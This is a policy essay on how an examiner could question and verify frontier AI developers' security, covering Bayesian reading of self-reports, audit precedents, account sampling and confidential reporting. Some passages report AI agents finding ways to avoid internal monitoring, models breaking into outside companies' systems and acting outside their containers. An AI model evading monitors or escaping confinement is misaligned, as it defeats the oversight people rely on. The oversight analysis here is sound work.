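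Suppose 30 of 100 developers have been compromised, 15 of those 30 notice, and 12 of those 15 say so when asked. The other 18 compromised developers answer "no", three because they hide the compromise and 15 because they never noticed it. The 70 developers that were not compromised also answer "no", so 18 of the 88 "no" answers are wrong. A "no" therefore lowers the chance that a given developer was compromised from 30% to about 20%.

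The general formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Let p be the chance of compromise before asking, d the chance that a compromised firm noticed, and c the chance that a firm that noticed says so:

> P(compromised, given "no") = p(1 − dc) ÷ [p(1 − dc) + (1 − p)]
>
> = 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) + 0.7]
>
> = 0.18 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.20

The formula assumes that no firm reports a compromise that didn't happen.

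If five developers all answer "no", and their cases are independent, the chance that at least one was compromised is 1 − (0.70 ÷ 0.88)⁵, or about 68%, down from 83% before anyone asked. An examiner who reported that "no developer has been compromised" would therefore more likely than not be wrong. Under these assumptions, all five would answer "no" 53% of the time, even though on average one or two of the five had been compromised.

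The result depends much more on detection than on honesty:

| Chance the firm noticed | Chance it says so | Chance it was compromised, after a "no" | Chance at least one of five was, after five noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 28% | 81% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 100% | 18% | 62% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 43% |
| 90% | 100% | 4% | 19% |

An amnesty could at most make every firm perfectly honest, which would lower the single-firm figure only from 20% to 18%. Raising detection from 50% to 90% instead would lower it to 11%. An amnesty is still useful because the examiner would learn of a real incident from each extra "yes", but firms cannot report incidents they never detected. Detection may be below 50% against a skilled state attacker, given how few organisations noticed the SolarWinds campaign before it was announced.

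Logs that cover only a short period can have the same effect as poor monitoring. The draft question covers 45 months. If a developer has logs for only the last nine, and it notices half the compromises those logs cover and none of the others, its overall chance of noticing a compromise is 10%. This is the top row of the table, where a "no" lowers the estimate only from 30% to 28%. The date of the earliest log therefore affects the result more than anything else the developer is likely to write about its past.

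The result also depends on the starting figure. An examiner who began at 60% would still put the probability of compromise at 47% after a "no". People will disagree about where to start, so it is better to publish a range, or to state only how far the answer should shift an estimate. A "no" multiplies the odds of compromise by 1 − dc, which is 0.6 in the first example.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the five-firm figure, because developers share suppliers. In the extreme case, a compromise could come only through one supplier and would reach all five developers or none. If each developer then noticed and reported it independently, five noes would lower the chance of a compromise from 30% to about 3%, because all five would be unlikely to miss or hide it. If all five relied on the same monitoring product, and so either all noticed or none did, the chance would fall only to about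 18%. A map of shared suppliers, which should include suppliers of security software, helps the examiner judge which case is closer to the truth.

### Reading a long list of incidents

The same reasoning applies to developers that answer "yes". Suppose that Alder, one of the invented developers in the access question, suffered ten compromises, noticed two and honestly reports both. Birch suffered five, noticed four and reports all four. Ranking the two by their answers would put Alder first, although it had twice as many compromises and is unaware of eight of them.

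The examiner can often use the rest of the answer to tell these cases apart. If Birch's own monitoring caught its four incidents within days, and its logs cover the whole period, the list mostly reflects good detection. If outsiders told Alder about both of its incidents months later, there were probably others that nobody reported to it. The share of incidents a developer found itself, and how long it took to find them, are therefore better measures than the total, though they are still imperfect because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found.

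A developer that improves its monitoring after the first examination will probably report more incidents in the second, including some that began years earlier. If the examiner or the press treats that increase as evidence of a decline in security, other developers will have a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents. The examiner can guard against this by asking about detection in every round and publishing incident counts only alongside the answers.

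## Checking whether the answers are true

A developer can give a wrong answer because it is lying, misread the question, or does not know what is happening on its own systems. An examiner who has only the completed questionnaire cannot tell which of these is the reason. Checks range from requiring a signature on the answers to searching the company's computers for traces of intruders. Checks that can reveal more usually need more time and access.

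### Six ways to check an answer

The costs below are rough estimates of examiners' working time at one developer.

| Check | False answer it would catch | Cost | Access the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Few, but it discourages deliberate lies | Almost nothing | None |
| Documents | A review that never happened, or a number that does not match the permission list | One week | Policies, permission lists and test reports |
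| Interviews | A written procedure that staff do not follow | One week | Private conversations with engineers as well as managers |
| Sampled records | A practice that happens less often than the company claims | One to two weeks | Complete lists and logs from which the examiner picks |
| Technical testing | A control that exists but does not work | Two to six weeks for each control | Accounts on the company's systems and written permission to attack them |
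| Search for past intrusion | An honest "no" from a company that missed a break-in | Several months | Logs and copies of disks from the most sensitive systems |

A signature makes lying riskier if a law punishes false statements, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Documents are quick to read, but a company can write a policy just for the examination. A permission list is harder to fake if an employee exports it from the live system while the examiner watches. In interviews, the examiner learns most from the people who do the work. If Birch, one of the invented developers, reports that managers review access every quarter, the examiner can ask two managers separately to describe their latest review.

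DIBCAC, the centre that inspects American defence contractors, uses a less intensive substitute for full technical testing. In the process DIBCAC (2020) describes, the contractor first assesses itself. Assessors then review its documents, discuss them with staff, and finally watch employees demonstrate the controls to validate them. An AI developer's employee could similarly demonstrate that an ordinary researcher's account cannot open the model weights. The examiner should choose which account to try, because the employee will naturally pick one with the correct restrictions.

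METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) gives an idea of what a full technical test requires and can find. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had three weeks of deep access to the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. Before the test, OpenAI could have truthfully told an examiner that it monitored its agents. It has since extended the monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

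An examiner could test protection against theft with a dummy file that looks like a set of model weights. A tester with an ordinary employee's account would try to copy it out of the company, and the examiner would record whether anyone noticed. The two sides should agree in writing on which systems the tester may touch, especially since models got into outside companies' systems during security tests in 2026.

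Only a search for past intrusion deals with compromises that the company never noticed. Specialists go through logs and copies of disks looking for signs of attackers, such as unexplained accounts or unusual transfers of data. In the earlier example, a developer's "no" lowered the chance that it had been compromised from 30% to about 20%. Suppose specialists then search and find nothing, and that such a search would reveal 60% of the compromises the developer had missed or hidden. The chance falls to about 9%:

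> (0.18 × 0.4) ÷ (0.18 × 0.4 + 0.70) ≈ 0.09

The 60% figure is invented. It would be much lower if the intruder had deleted the logs, or if the company had kept them for only a few months.

### Self-assessment and inspection of US defence contractors

American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have to meet 110 security requirements. They assess themselves and report a score between −203 and 110 to the Department of Defense. The department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns these scores only "Low" confidence because the companies generate them. Even so, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department mostly relied on contractors' word and verified compliance only in some instances.

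A company's score for its own security can be far higher than the score outside assessors give it. LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company with two US Navy contracts, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, on a scale that goes down to −203. Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle claims that it had knowingly billed the Navy without having the required controls. That is about three-quarters of the $682,193 it received under the contracts in the period concerned, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* notes that the claims are allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

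The assessment centre's results are a better guide to contractors in general than one prosecuted company. In about 2022, README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* quoted the centre's director, who said his staff had assessed 220 contractors over three years and three-quarters had failed to put baseline controls in place. He did not give the scores these contractors had reported for themselves, so the average gap between reported and assessed scores is unknown. The failure rate also would not distinguish a contractor that narrowly failed from LOGZONE.

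The situation may have improved since. Cybersecurity Dive reported a 2026 survey of 302 contractors by the consulting firm CyberSheath, in which the average self-assessed score was 51, up from −12 in 2024. Over the same period, the share of contractors with high confidence in their own scores fell from 94% to 65%, perhaps because they had learned how much evidence an assessor would want or had noticed the prosecutions. Of the companies that went through an outside review, 63% passed at the first attempt. This is far better than one in four, but companies that feel ready are probably more likely to book a review. These figures are also self-reported, since they come from contractors' answers to a survey.

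Outside reviews are expensive. Petronella Technology Group, a security company, repeats the Department of Defense's estimates that a small contractor would spend $37,196 over three years if it assesses itself and $104,670 for an outside assessment. About 40,000 contractors would have needed an outside assessment under a plan described in 2021. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the phase that would have required them, and kept to self-assessments and selected government inspections while a task force reviewed the programme. Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) reports that the department blamed the administrative burden and its need to take on more suppliers quickly. Neither reason applies strongly to half a dozen AI developers, which are among the richest companies in the world and have far more to lose.

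Outside assessors also need to be checked. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for verifying that its accreditation body had authorised only assessors who met all the requirements. The same concern applies to the auditors under the White House accord.

### Australia's common audit of about 300 firms

Australia has the closest model for a common questionnaire whose answers are checked. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds. In late 2019 it asked firms whether they complied with its information security standard. About 100 admitted shortcomings and asked for more time, but most gave generally positive accounts. Summerhayes (2020), a member of APRA's executive board, reported in his speech *Strengthening the chain* that its specialists had since reviewed some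 of these firms and found significant weaknesses "in every instance". The specialists may have picked firms they were already worried about, so the rest may have been better. Still, APRA decided to stop relying on boards' own assurances.

APRA required each firm to hire an independent auditor. *CPS 234 Tripartite Review*, by Farthing and Green of Grant Thornton, explains that the auditor assessed the firm against 21 control objectives taken from the standard and reported to both the firm's board and APRA. Each firm chose its own auditor, but APRA could insist on approving the choice, and an auditor that had previously reviewed the firm's compliance might not count as independent. Grant Thornton sold about a dozen of these audits. RSM, another audit firm, adds that auditors had to examine whether controls were well designed and had worked throughout the previous 12 months.

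APRA started with nine pilot audits in 2021. By February 2023 it had reports on 55 banks and other deposit-takers, 12 insurers and nine superannuation funds. In July 2023, APRA expected more than 300 firms to have taken part by the end of that year (*Cyber security stocktake exposes gaps*). The exercise was largely complete by June 2024, though some firms were still fixing what the auditors had found, according to APRA's *Senate Estimates opening statement, June 2024*.

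In the first group of reports, covering about a quarter of the firms, the most common problems were:

- incomplete lists of important systems and data
- too little checking of suppliers' security
- weak programmes for testing controls
- incident response plans that firms did not regularly review or rehearse
- too little review of security by internal auditors
- late or inconsistent reports to APRA about incidents and weaknesses

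The stocktake does not give the share of firms with each problem. In February 2023 someone asked under freedom of information law what percentage of the audited firms complied, and APRA (2023) replied that it did not have this information available, although auditors had produced 76 reports using the same 21 objectives. An examiner of AI developers can avoid this by giving every auditor the same form, with a fixed set of defined verdicts for each question.

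APRA's experience also suggests that firms will admit weaknesses if asked specific questions. *Improving cyber resilience* (APRA, 2021) describes a separate survey in which 35% of firms said they had not tested their backups for critical systems in the past year, 22% had not tested their incident response plans, and 60% had not assessed how all their technology suppliers tested their security. These questions were about specific actions in a specific period, whereas in 2019 APRA had asked firms to judge their own compliance. The survey may have covered a different mix of firms, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it supports asking for facts before paying anyone to verify them.

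Some of the audited firms had accepted their suppliers' security claims without checking them. An AI developer could do the same. If Birch states that no one at its cloud host can read its weights, the examiner should find out whether Birch has tested this or is repeating what the host told it.

Mitch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from seven US security compliance regimes outside defence, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified verification as one of four elements that a regime needs, along with a capable institution, clear requirements and enforcement. Regimes that were weak in any of these were less effective and left more gaps in security. Their proposed regimes for AI developers all include outside checks. The government-enforced regime would begin with a self-assessment, assign each developer to a tier according to risk, and then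 add inspections and government penetration tests. The two less demanding versions would be cheaper and use regular vulnerability scans and a periodic outside audit. However, a vulnerability scan finds known technical flaws and would not show that too many employees can copy a file.

### What level of assurance the checks support

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the organisation.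 They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company on any important matter.

A questionnaire alone would support AAL-1 at most, and probably not even that, because the best current assessments include tests run by outsiders. Adding documents, interviews and sampled records would bring an examination closer to AAL-2, especially if the examiner chose the records. Technical testing would bring it closer still. None of these methods would reach AAL-4, because a company determined to deceive the examiner could provide a copy of its logs with the damaging entries removed.

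Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that 94 people can obtain a developer's weights might lapse when the developer moves the weights to another data centre. Otherwise, readers could still be relying on the number a year after the move.

### The access that outside assessors already have

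By late 2026 some outsiders had much more access than a questionnaire provides. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

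OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements could save an examiner a lot of time, because the assessors already know the systems and the people. METR already works inside both companies, so it could in principle put the same questions to both. But the companies set up the access mainly to study how models behave, and an agreement made for that purpose might not let an assessor check who can copy the weights, or share the answers with an examiner. The redaction rights matter more for security than for most subjects, because nearly every useful detail about a company's defences is confidential. An examiner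 relying on such a report would need to read the unredacted version.

METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

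Someone who scored Anthropic on its public report alone would have rated its monitoring higher than METR did. However, the review concerned misaligned models rather than theft, and at another company the unpublished material might be reassuring.

Members of Congress had much less success in August. Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August asking for logs and other information about the incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside systems. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), dated 2 September, calls both companies' replies insufficient because neither released the logs. It adds that Anthropic did not fully answer most of the questions, including how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside the container meant to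 confine it, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar asked for fuller answers by 15 September.

This is Casar's account, and the companies may have had good reasons to refuse. Raw logs of a break-in can contain another company's data and show how to repeat the attack, so publishing them would be reckless. But the members had no way to inspect the logs privately and could not compel an answer. Most of the security objection would disappear if an examiner asked to read the logs on the company's premises, and a company that still refused would need a different reason. The question about containers belongs in a common questionnaire, with a definition of what counts as acting outside a container.

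### Checking a sample of accounts

Some answers cover too many records to check individually. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 accounts with privileged access and states that each belongs to a person or program that still needs it. *Additional insights on common cyber resilience weaknesses* includes privileged access management among the problems APRA often saw, so the claim is worth testing. The examiner checks 59 accounts chosen at random, and all of them pass.

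If 5% of all the accounts were bad, each randomly chosen account would have a 95% chance of passing. The chance that all 59 passed would be:

> 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%, and it would be lower still if more of the accounts were bad. The examiner can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the accounts on the list would fail the check. To rule out a failure rate f with the same confidence, the number of accounts that must all pass is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up:

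| Failure rate to rule out | Accounts that must all pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the list hardly matters once it is much longer than the sample. For a short list, such as the 94 people at Alder who could obtain the weights without approval, the examiner can check everyone. If one of the 59 sampled accounts fails, the examiner can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 8% of all the accounts on the list would fail.

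This result is weaker than it sounds for a security examiner, because nearly 50 of the 1,000 accounts could still be bad and a thief needs only one. If an intruder controls a single account, the chance that the sample of 59 includes it is about 6%. Sampling works well for checking whether a company reviews access properly, but it is unlikely to find an intruder.

The sample also covers only accounts on the list. An old test account that nobody remembered to list can't be selected, and it is more likely than most to have a weak password. Incomplete lists were the first of the common problems that APRA's auditors found. To look for missing accounts, the examiner can sample accounts from the logs of who opened the weights and check that each is on the list. This would still miss an unlisted account that nobody had used.

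The check itself can also be weak. If the examiner asks only whether a manager approved each account, all 59 will pass when the manager approves everything. Even a fairly good check that catches 70% of bad accounts raises the upper limit on their share from about 5% to about 7%. The examiner must also choose the accounts after receiving the list, because a company that chose them or knew them in advance could fix those 59 and leave the others.

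Examining more developers makes it more likely that at least one will look good by luck. Suppose 5% of accounts are bad at each of the six developers, and 59 accounts are checked at each. Each developer has about a 5% chance of having no bad accounts in its sample, so the chance that at least one developer does is about 26%. That developer would look better than the others by luck. Checking 93 accounts at each developer would reduce the chance of this from 26% to 5%.

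### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an examiner has 60 weeks of staff time to check six developers' answers to 40 questions each. An equal split allows ten weeks for each developer and little more than a day for each answer, which is enough time to read a document but not to find out whether a control works.

It would be better to check every developer lightly and keep about half the time for checking a few answers thoroughly. The examiner could spend three weeks at each developer on documents, interviews and sampled records, which takes 18 weeks. Running the dummy-file test at all six might take another 12 weeks and would give one technical result comparable across the group. The remaining 30 weeks would allow five thorough checks of six weeks each, about the effort that METR and Redwood Research put into checking OpenAI's monitoring.

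The examiner should choose those five after the replies arrive. If the developers knew the subjects beforehand, they would take most care over those answers. Several kinds of answer deserve priority:

- An answer that would do great harm if it were false, such as a claim that no outside company's staff can read the weights.
- An answer that conflicts with another source, for example when a developer and its cloud host describe the same access differently.
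- An answer much better than the other developers gave. It may be true, but LOGZONE's perfect score was also much better than the average contractor's.
- An answer about a control that companies often get wrong.

*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten requirements that defence contractors most often failed. Approved encryption and multifactor login came first and second. Three of the ten concerned logs: reviewing which events to record, raising an alert when logging fails, and analysing the records. Logging failures would undermine any claim by an AI developer that nobody had broken in, so it would be sensible for at least one thorough check to cover logging.

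The examiner could pick one of the five at random. Each answer would have only a one in 240 chance of being picked, so this would hardly deter a lie about a single answer. But it would occasionally reveal a problem in an area where nobody had thought to look.

Developers should be able to correct their answers only until the examiner announces which ones it will check. A correction made shortly before then often means that someone has only just looked at the records, which is useful for the examiner to know and takes it no effort to find out. The examiner should also record which answers it checked and how thoroughly, because a developer that received two thorough checks will probably have more known weaknesses than one that received none.

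## Reporting results and protecting answers when the firms are few

Once the examiner has checked the answers, someone has to decide what to disclose and to whom. The SEC could safely publish percentages for the 106 firms in its first cybersecurity sweep, largely because readers did not know which firms it had examined. But readers will know which frontier developers an examiner has questioned. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have registered.

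### What a count gives away

Suppose an examiner reports only that two of six developers suffered a serious compromise. An outsider is left with 15 possible pairs, but each developer can narrow them further because it knows its own answer. Each of the two compromised developers learns that exactly one of the other five was also compromised. Each of the remaining four is left with ten possible pairs.

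Public knowledge narrows this further. The six here are the invented developers Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Hazel, plus a sixth, Rowan.

| What a reader knows besides the count | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Birch has announced a compromise | 5 |
| Alder and Cedar have also told customers that they had none | 3 |
| Elm has said the same | 2 |
| Hazel has said the same | 1: Birch and Rowan |

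The two firms can be identified without a leak. A large bank that uses several models can ask each of the six developers whether it was one of the two. The four that weren't can truthfully say so, and have a strong commercial reason to. The bank can then identify the other two from their silence. The count protects them only if all six firms keep their own results private.

Readers can learn as much from several other figures. If a first report covers five developers, one of them compromised, and a later report on the same period adds a sixth developer and counts two compromised, readers can tell that the sixth was compromised. Publishing an average is no safer. If six developers have an average of 35 people with access to weights, the total is 210, so a developer with 94 can work out that the other five have 116 between them. If five of the developers shared their numbers with each other,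 they could calculate the sixth's exactly.

Statistical agencies often withhold any count based on very few respondents, but that rule fails when there are only six developers. If the examiner required at least three developers on each side of every result, it could publish only even splits, and readers could infer from a blank that the split was uneven.

### Five ways to report

| Form | The public | Customers | Attackers | Rivals |
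|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for named firms | Can hold each firm to account | Can compare suppliers | Learn whom to attack, and perhaps how | See one another's weaknesses and can use them in sales |
| Grouped counts | Learns how common a weakness is | Learn little about their own supplier | Get a short list of targets | Can often work out the names |
| Practices without counts | Learns what good and bad security look like | Get questions to ask their supplier | Learn little if firms have fixed the weakness | Get ideas to copy |
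| Private letter to each firm, with its relative position | Learns nothing | Learn nothing unless the firm may show them the letter | Learn nothing unless the letter leaks | Learn their own position and something about the others |
| Classified annex | Learns nothing | Learn nothing | Learn nothing unless they steal it | Learn nothing |

The AI Safety Index already grades firms by name, but its grades are based on published material and voluntary answers, so an attacker learns little new from them. An examiner's grades would be based on tests of real systems. A low grade for protecting model weights would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service choosing a target.

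Private letters are the most useful form for the developers, but telling a firm its relative position can also reveal another firm's answer. Suppose Birch has 38 people with standing access and learns from its letter that it has the fourth-lowest number of the six firms and that the median is 34. With six firms, the median is the average of the third and fourth values, so Birch can work out that the developer just below it has 30. It would be better to tell Birch how far it is from a fixed standard and whether it is well above or below most of the group.

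A classified annex suits details that the government needs to defend developers against foreign governments. But engineers without a security clearance cannot read it, and they may include the people who would have to fix a weakness shared by several firms. DIGIT, as a state office, cannot classify anything itself.

For a group of six, the best public report probably describes practices and shared weaknesses in words. It should also name the developers that took part and any that refused, and explain how the examiner checked the answers. A count is harmless when it reflects well on everybody, for example if all six keep complete access logs for a year. The rest belongs in private letters and a restricted file for the agencies that need it.

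### Computing totals without seeing the answers

Firms can use cryptography to pool sensitive answers without giving them to an examiner. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that researchers at MIT built for this, called Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement. The researchers wanted to avoid relying on a trusted third party because someone could break into that party and steal the data (Help Net Security, *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*).

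A computation runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies agree on a common list of security measures and on the totals they want.
2. Each company enters its data by hand at a terminal with no network connection, which encrypts it.
3. A central computer adds up the encrypted numbers without being able to read them.
4. Each company uses its own secret key to help unlock the total. No individual company's data comes out.

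Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* calls the technique threshold homomorphic encryption. "Homomorphic" means a computer can do arithmetic on the encrypted values, and "threshold" means unlocking the result requires several keys.

A simpler method lets a group learn a total without any firm revealing its own number. Alder has 94 people who can obtain weights without approval, Birch has 116 and Cedar has 40. Each firm splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two firms.

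| | Piece for Alder | Piece for Birch | Piece for Cedar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's number | 500 | −320 | −86 | 94 |
| Birch's number | −200 | 700 | −384 | 116 |
| Cedar's number | 15 | −410 | 435 | 40 |
| Total that each developer announces | 315 | −30 | −35 | 250 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums come to 250, the true total. A real system would draw the pieces so that each one looks completely random.

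MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees, contributed data on 50 security incidents to SCRAM. The researchers matched the incidents to a standard list of nearly 200 security measures to see which missing steps could have prevented them. Three kinds of failure had each caused losses totalling more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, allowing communication through unauthorised network ports (the numbered channels through which computers exchange data), and managing logs poorly. Every company said that it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them accounted for many of the expensive losses. The researchers could see this gap between policy and practice without reading any one company's records.

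Accounts of the numbers differ. Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) reports that the first computations covered six firms, 171 measures and 49 incidents. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that one company had entered its data in the wrong format, which might explain the missing firm. The paper, which proposes a rival system, also describes SCRAM as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add.

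That mistake shows a serious drawback for an examiner, who cannot check individual answers because nobody can read them. An honest error may produce a strange total, but a plausible lie would go unnoticed. The examiner could inspect each developer's records and watch someone enter the verified number, but would then have seen the answer anyway. SCRAM is better suited to developers that want to compare data among themselves, such as how much each kind of incident cost them.

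Encryption also doesn't protect small counts. It hides the individual answers during the calculation, but a result of "two of six" reveals as much when SCRAM produces it as when an examiner adds up the forms. In the three-developer example, Alder can still subtract its 94 and learn that Birch and Cedar have 156 between them. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, used linear programming to show that SCRAM's results could reveal sensitive information about individual participants. The method can find the highest and lowest values each hidden answer could have, given the published totals. For example, if six developers had seven incidents in total and each had at least one, then five had exactly one and the sixth had two, and the developer with two knows everyone else's number.

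The usual remedy is to add random errors to the answers. In the classic version, called randomised response, each developer privately tosses a coin. On heads it answers truthfully. On tails it tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" then proves nothing about the developer, but the examiner can correct for the coins. If n developers answer and Y of them say yes, the estimated number of compromised developers is:

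> 2Y − n/2, with a standard error of 2 × √(n × 3/16)

With 106 firms, the standard error is about nine firms, or 8 percentage points, which is tolerable. With six firms, it is about 2.1 firms, or 35 percentage points. If the true number were two, the estimate would have about a one in six chance of falling below zero and about the same chance of being five or more.

Magrefty likewise found existing privacy methods inadequate for small groups and proposed two new ones. One turns a numerical answer into a series of yes-or-no questions before adding randomness. The other clusters similar values and reports a summary of each cluster. These may help when the answers are numbers spread over a wide range. I don't expect either to work for a count of compromises among six firms, because any version accurate enough to distinguish one compromise from two also reveals a good deal to the firms about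 each other.

MIT's researchers also wanted more participants, and told MIT News that data from 70 or 80 companies would let them put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defence failing. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) reports that a later survey using SCRAM had 84 respondents. There are fewer than 70 frontier AI developers, so an examination limited to them could not have that many participants.

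### Scoring each area separately

Weitzner's slides on cybersecurity in American towns and cities show how a single grade can hide a serious weakness. They give scores out of 100 for twelve areas, including 80 for backups, 76 for installing security fixes and 28 for incident response. A town with these scores would be badly prepared for a successful attack, even though the average of all twelve, 61, sounds acceptable.

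Averages are a worse measure of security against theft, because a thief needs only one way in. Suppose an examiner rates Alder and Birch from 0 to 4 in each of the questionnaire's seven areas and has set 3 as the minimum acceptable level.

| Area | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage and copying | 3 | 4 |
| Insiders | 3 | 4 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 1 |
| Internal AI agents | 3 | 4 |
| Test environments | 3 | 4 |
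| Logging | 3 | 4 |
| Incident response | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Areas below the minimum | None | Suppliers |

Birch's security is worse despite its better average, because staff at its cloud host can still reach the model weights. Giving suppliers more weight in the average would help, but somebody would have to decide how much, and a developer could still offset a fatal weakness with good marks elsewhere.

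Using the lowest level as the overall grade would reveal Birch's problem. But it would also treat every weakness as equally serious, although a company with poor rehearsals is in less immediate danger than one whose weights an outsider can copy. The examiner should set a separate minimum for each area, based on the attacker it is meant to stop, before the answers arrive. An examiner who sees the answers first may be tempted to choose a standard that most of the six firms already meet.

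The examiner should also note whether each level is based on the developer's word, documents or a test. If the developer does not know the answer, the examiner should record "not known" instead of a low level, because the two need different remedies.

### The examiner's file as a target

A file listing every developer's security weaknesses would save a thief months of work. Financial supervisors know this danger. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, disclosed that hackers had got into its email.

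*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers spied on more than 100 accounts. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* puts the number of emails at more than 150,000 and the start of the intrusion in June 2023. S&P Global Market Intelligence dates the intrusion from May 2023 to February 2025, when Microsoft alerted the OCC to suspicious activity. By either start date, the intruders had access for more than a year and a half.

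The hacked emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that the OCC used in its examinations. COINTURK FINANCE, a weaker source, adds that they covered banks' cybersecurity measures and assessments of their vulnerabilities. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in April 2025 that it was still unclear what the hackers had read. Even so, banks feared extortion and targeted attacks.

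JPMorgan Chase and BNY were the first banks to stop sending the OCC information electronically, and Banking Dive cites reports that Bank of America stopped too. Citi made no change because it had not routinely emailed classified information to the agency. GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing* quotes a former OCC enforcement official who saw the banks' response as a fundamental challenge to the agency's authority to examine them. If banks will do this to a regulator with strong legal powers, an AI developer could easily withdraw from a voluntary examination after a similar breach.

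Citi's practice suggests that the most important precaution is to keep sensitive material out of email. An examiner of AI developers can go further and leave most of that material with the developers.

| Material | Where the examiner keeps it | When the examiner deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, permission lists and copies of disks | Nowhere: the examiner reads them at the developer | No copy to delete |
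| Answers to the questionnaire | On a computer with no network connection, encrypted separately for each developer | After comparing them with the next round |
| Comparison tables and the map of shared suppliers | On a different offline computer, under code names | When the next round replaces them |
| Letters to developers | In a restricted archive, after delivery by hand | When the law allows |

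The examiner should ask for no more detail than it needs. The questionnaire can ask for the number of people with access rather than their names, which would help a spy recruit one of them. When the examiner reads a record on site, its notes need only identify the record, the date and the conclusion. The developer can keep the original for five years so that the examiner can return to it if there is a dispute. The RAISE Act already sets this retention period for passages that companies black out of their published frameworks.

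Keeping material off the network matters more than deleting it quickly. Suppose an examiner runs a round every year and deletes the raw records three months after each one. An intruder who stays for 20 months, about as long as the one at the OCC, would miss the records already deleted but still see those from at least one new round, and usually two. Code names also give little protection in a group of six, because anyone in the industry would recognise the developer that owns all its data centres or the one that builds its own chips.

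Deletion can conflict with laws on preserving government records, so an agency has to settle its deletion schedule with its lawyers and archivists before collecting anything. Auditors hired under the White House accord have more freedom, but developers should write the schedule into the contract and require prompt notice of any breach. The examiner should also answer the questions about access and logging that it asks developers, and have an outsider test its answers. Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act makes much of this law. It requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate security and delete it once they no longer need it.

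### What the law keeps confidential

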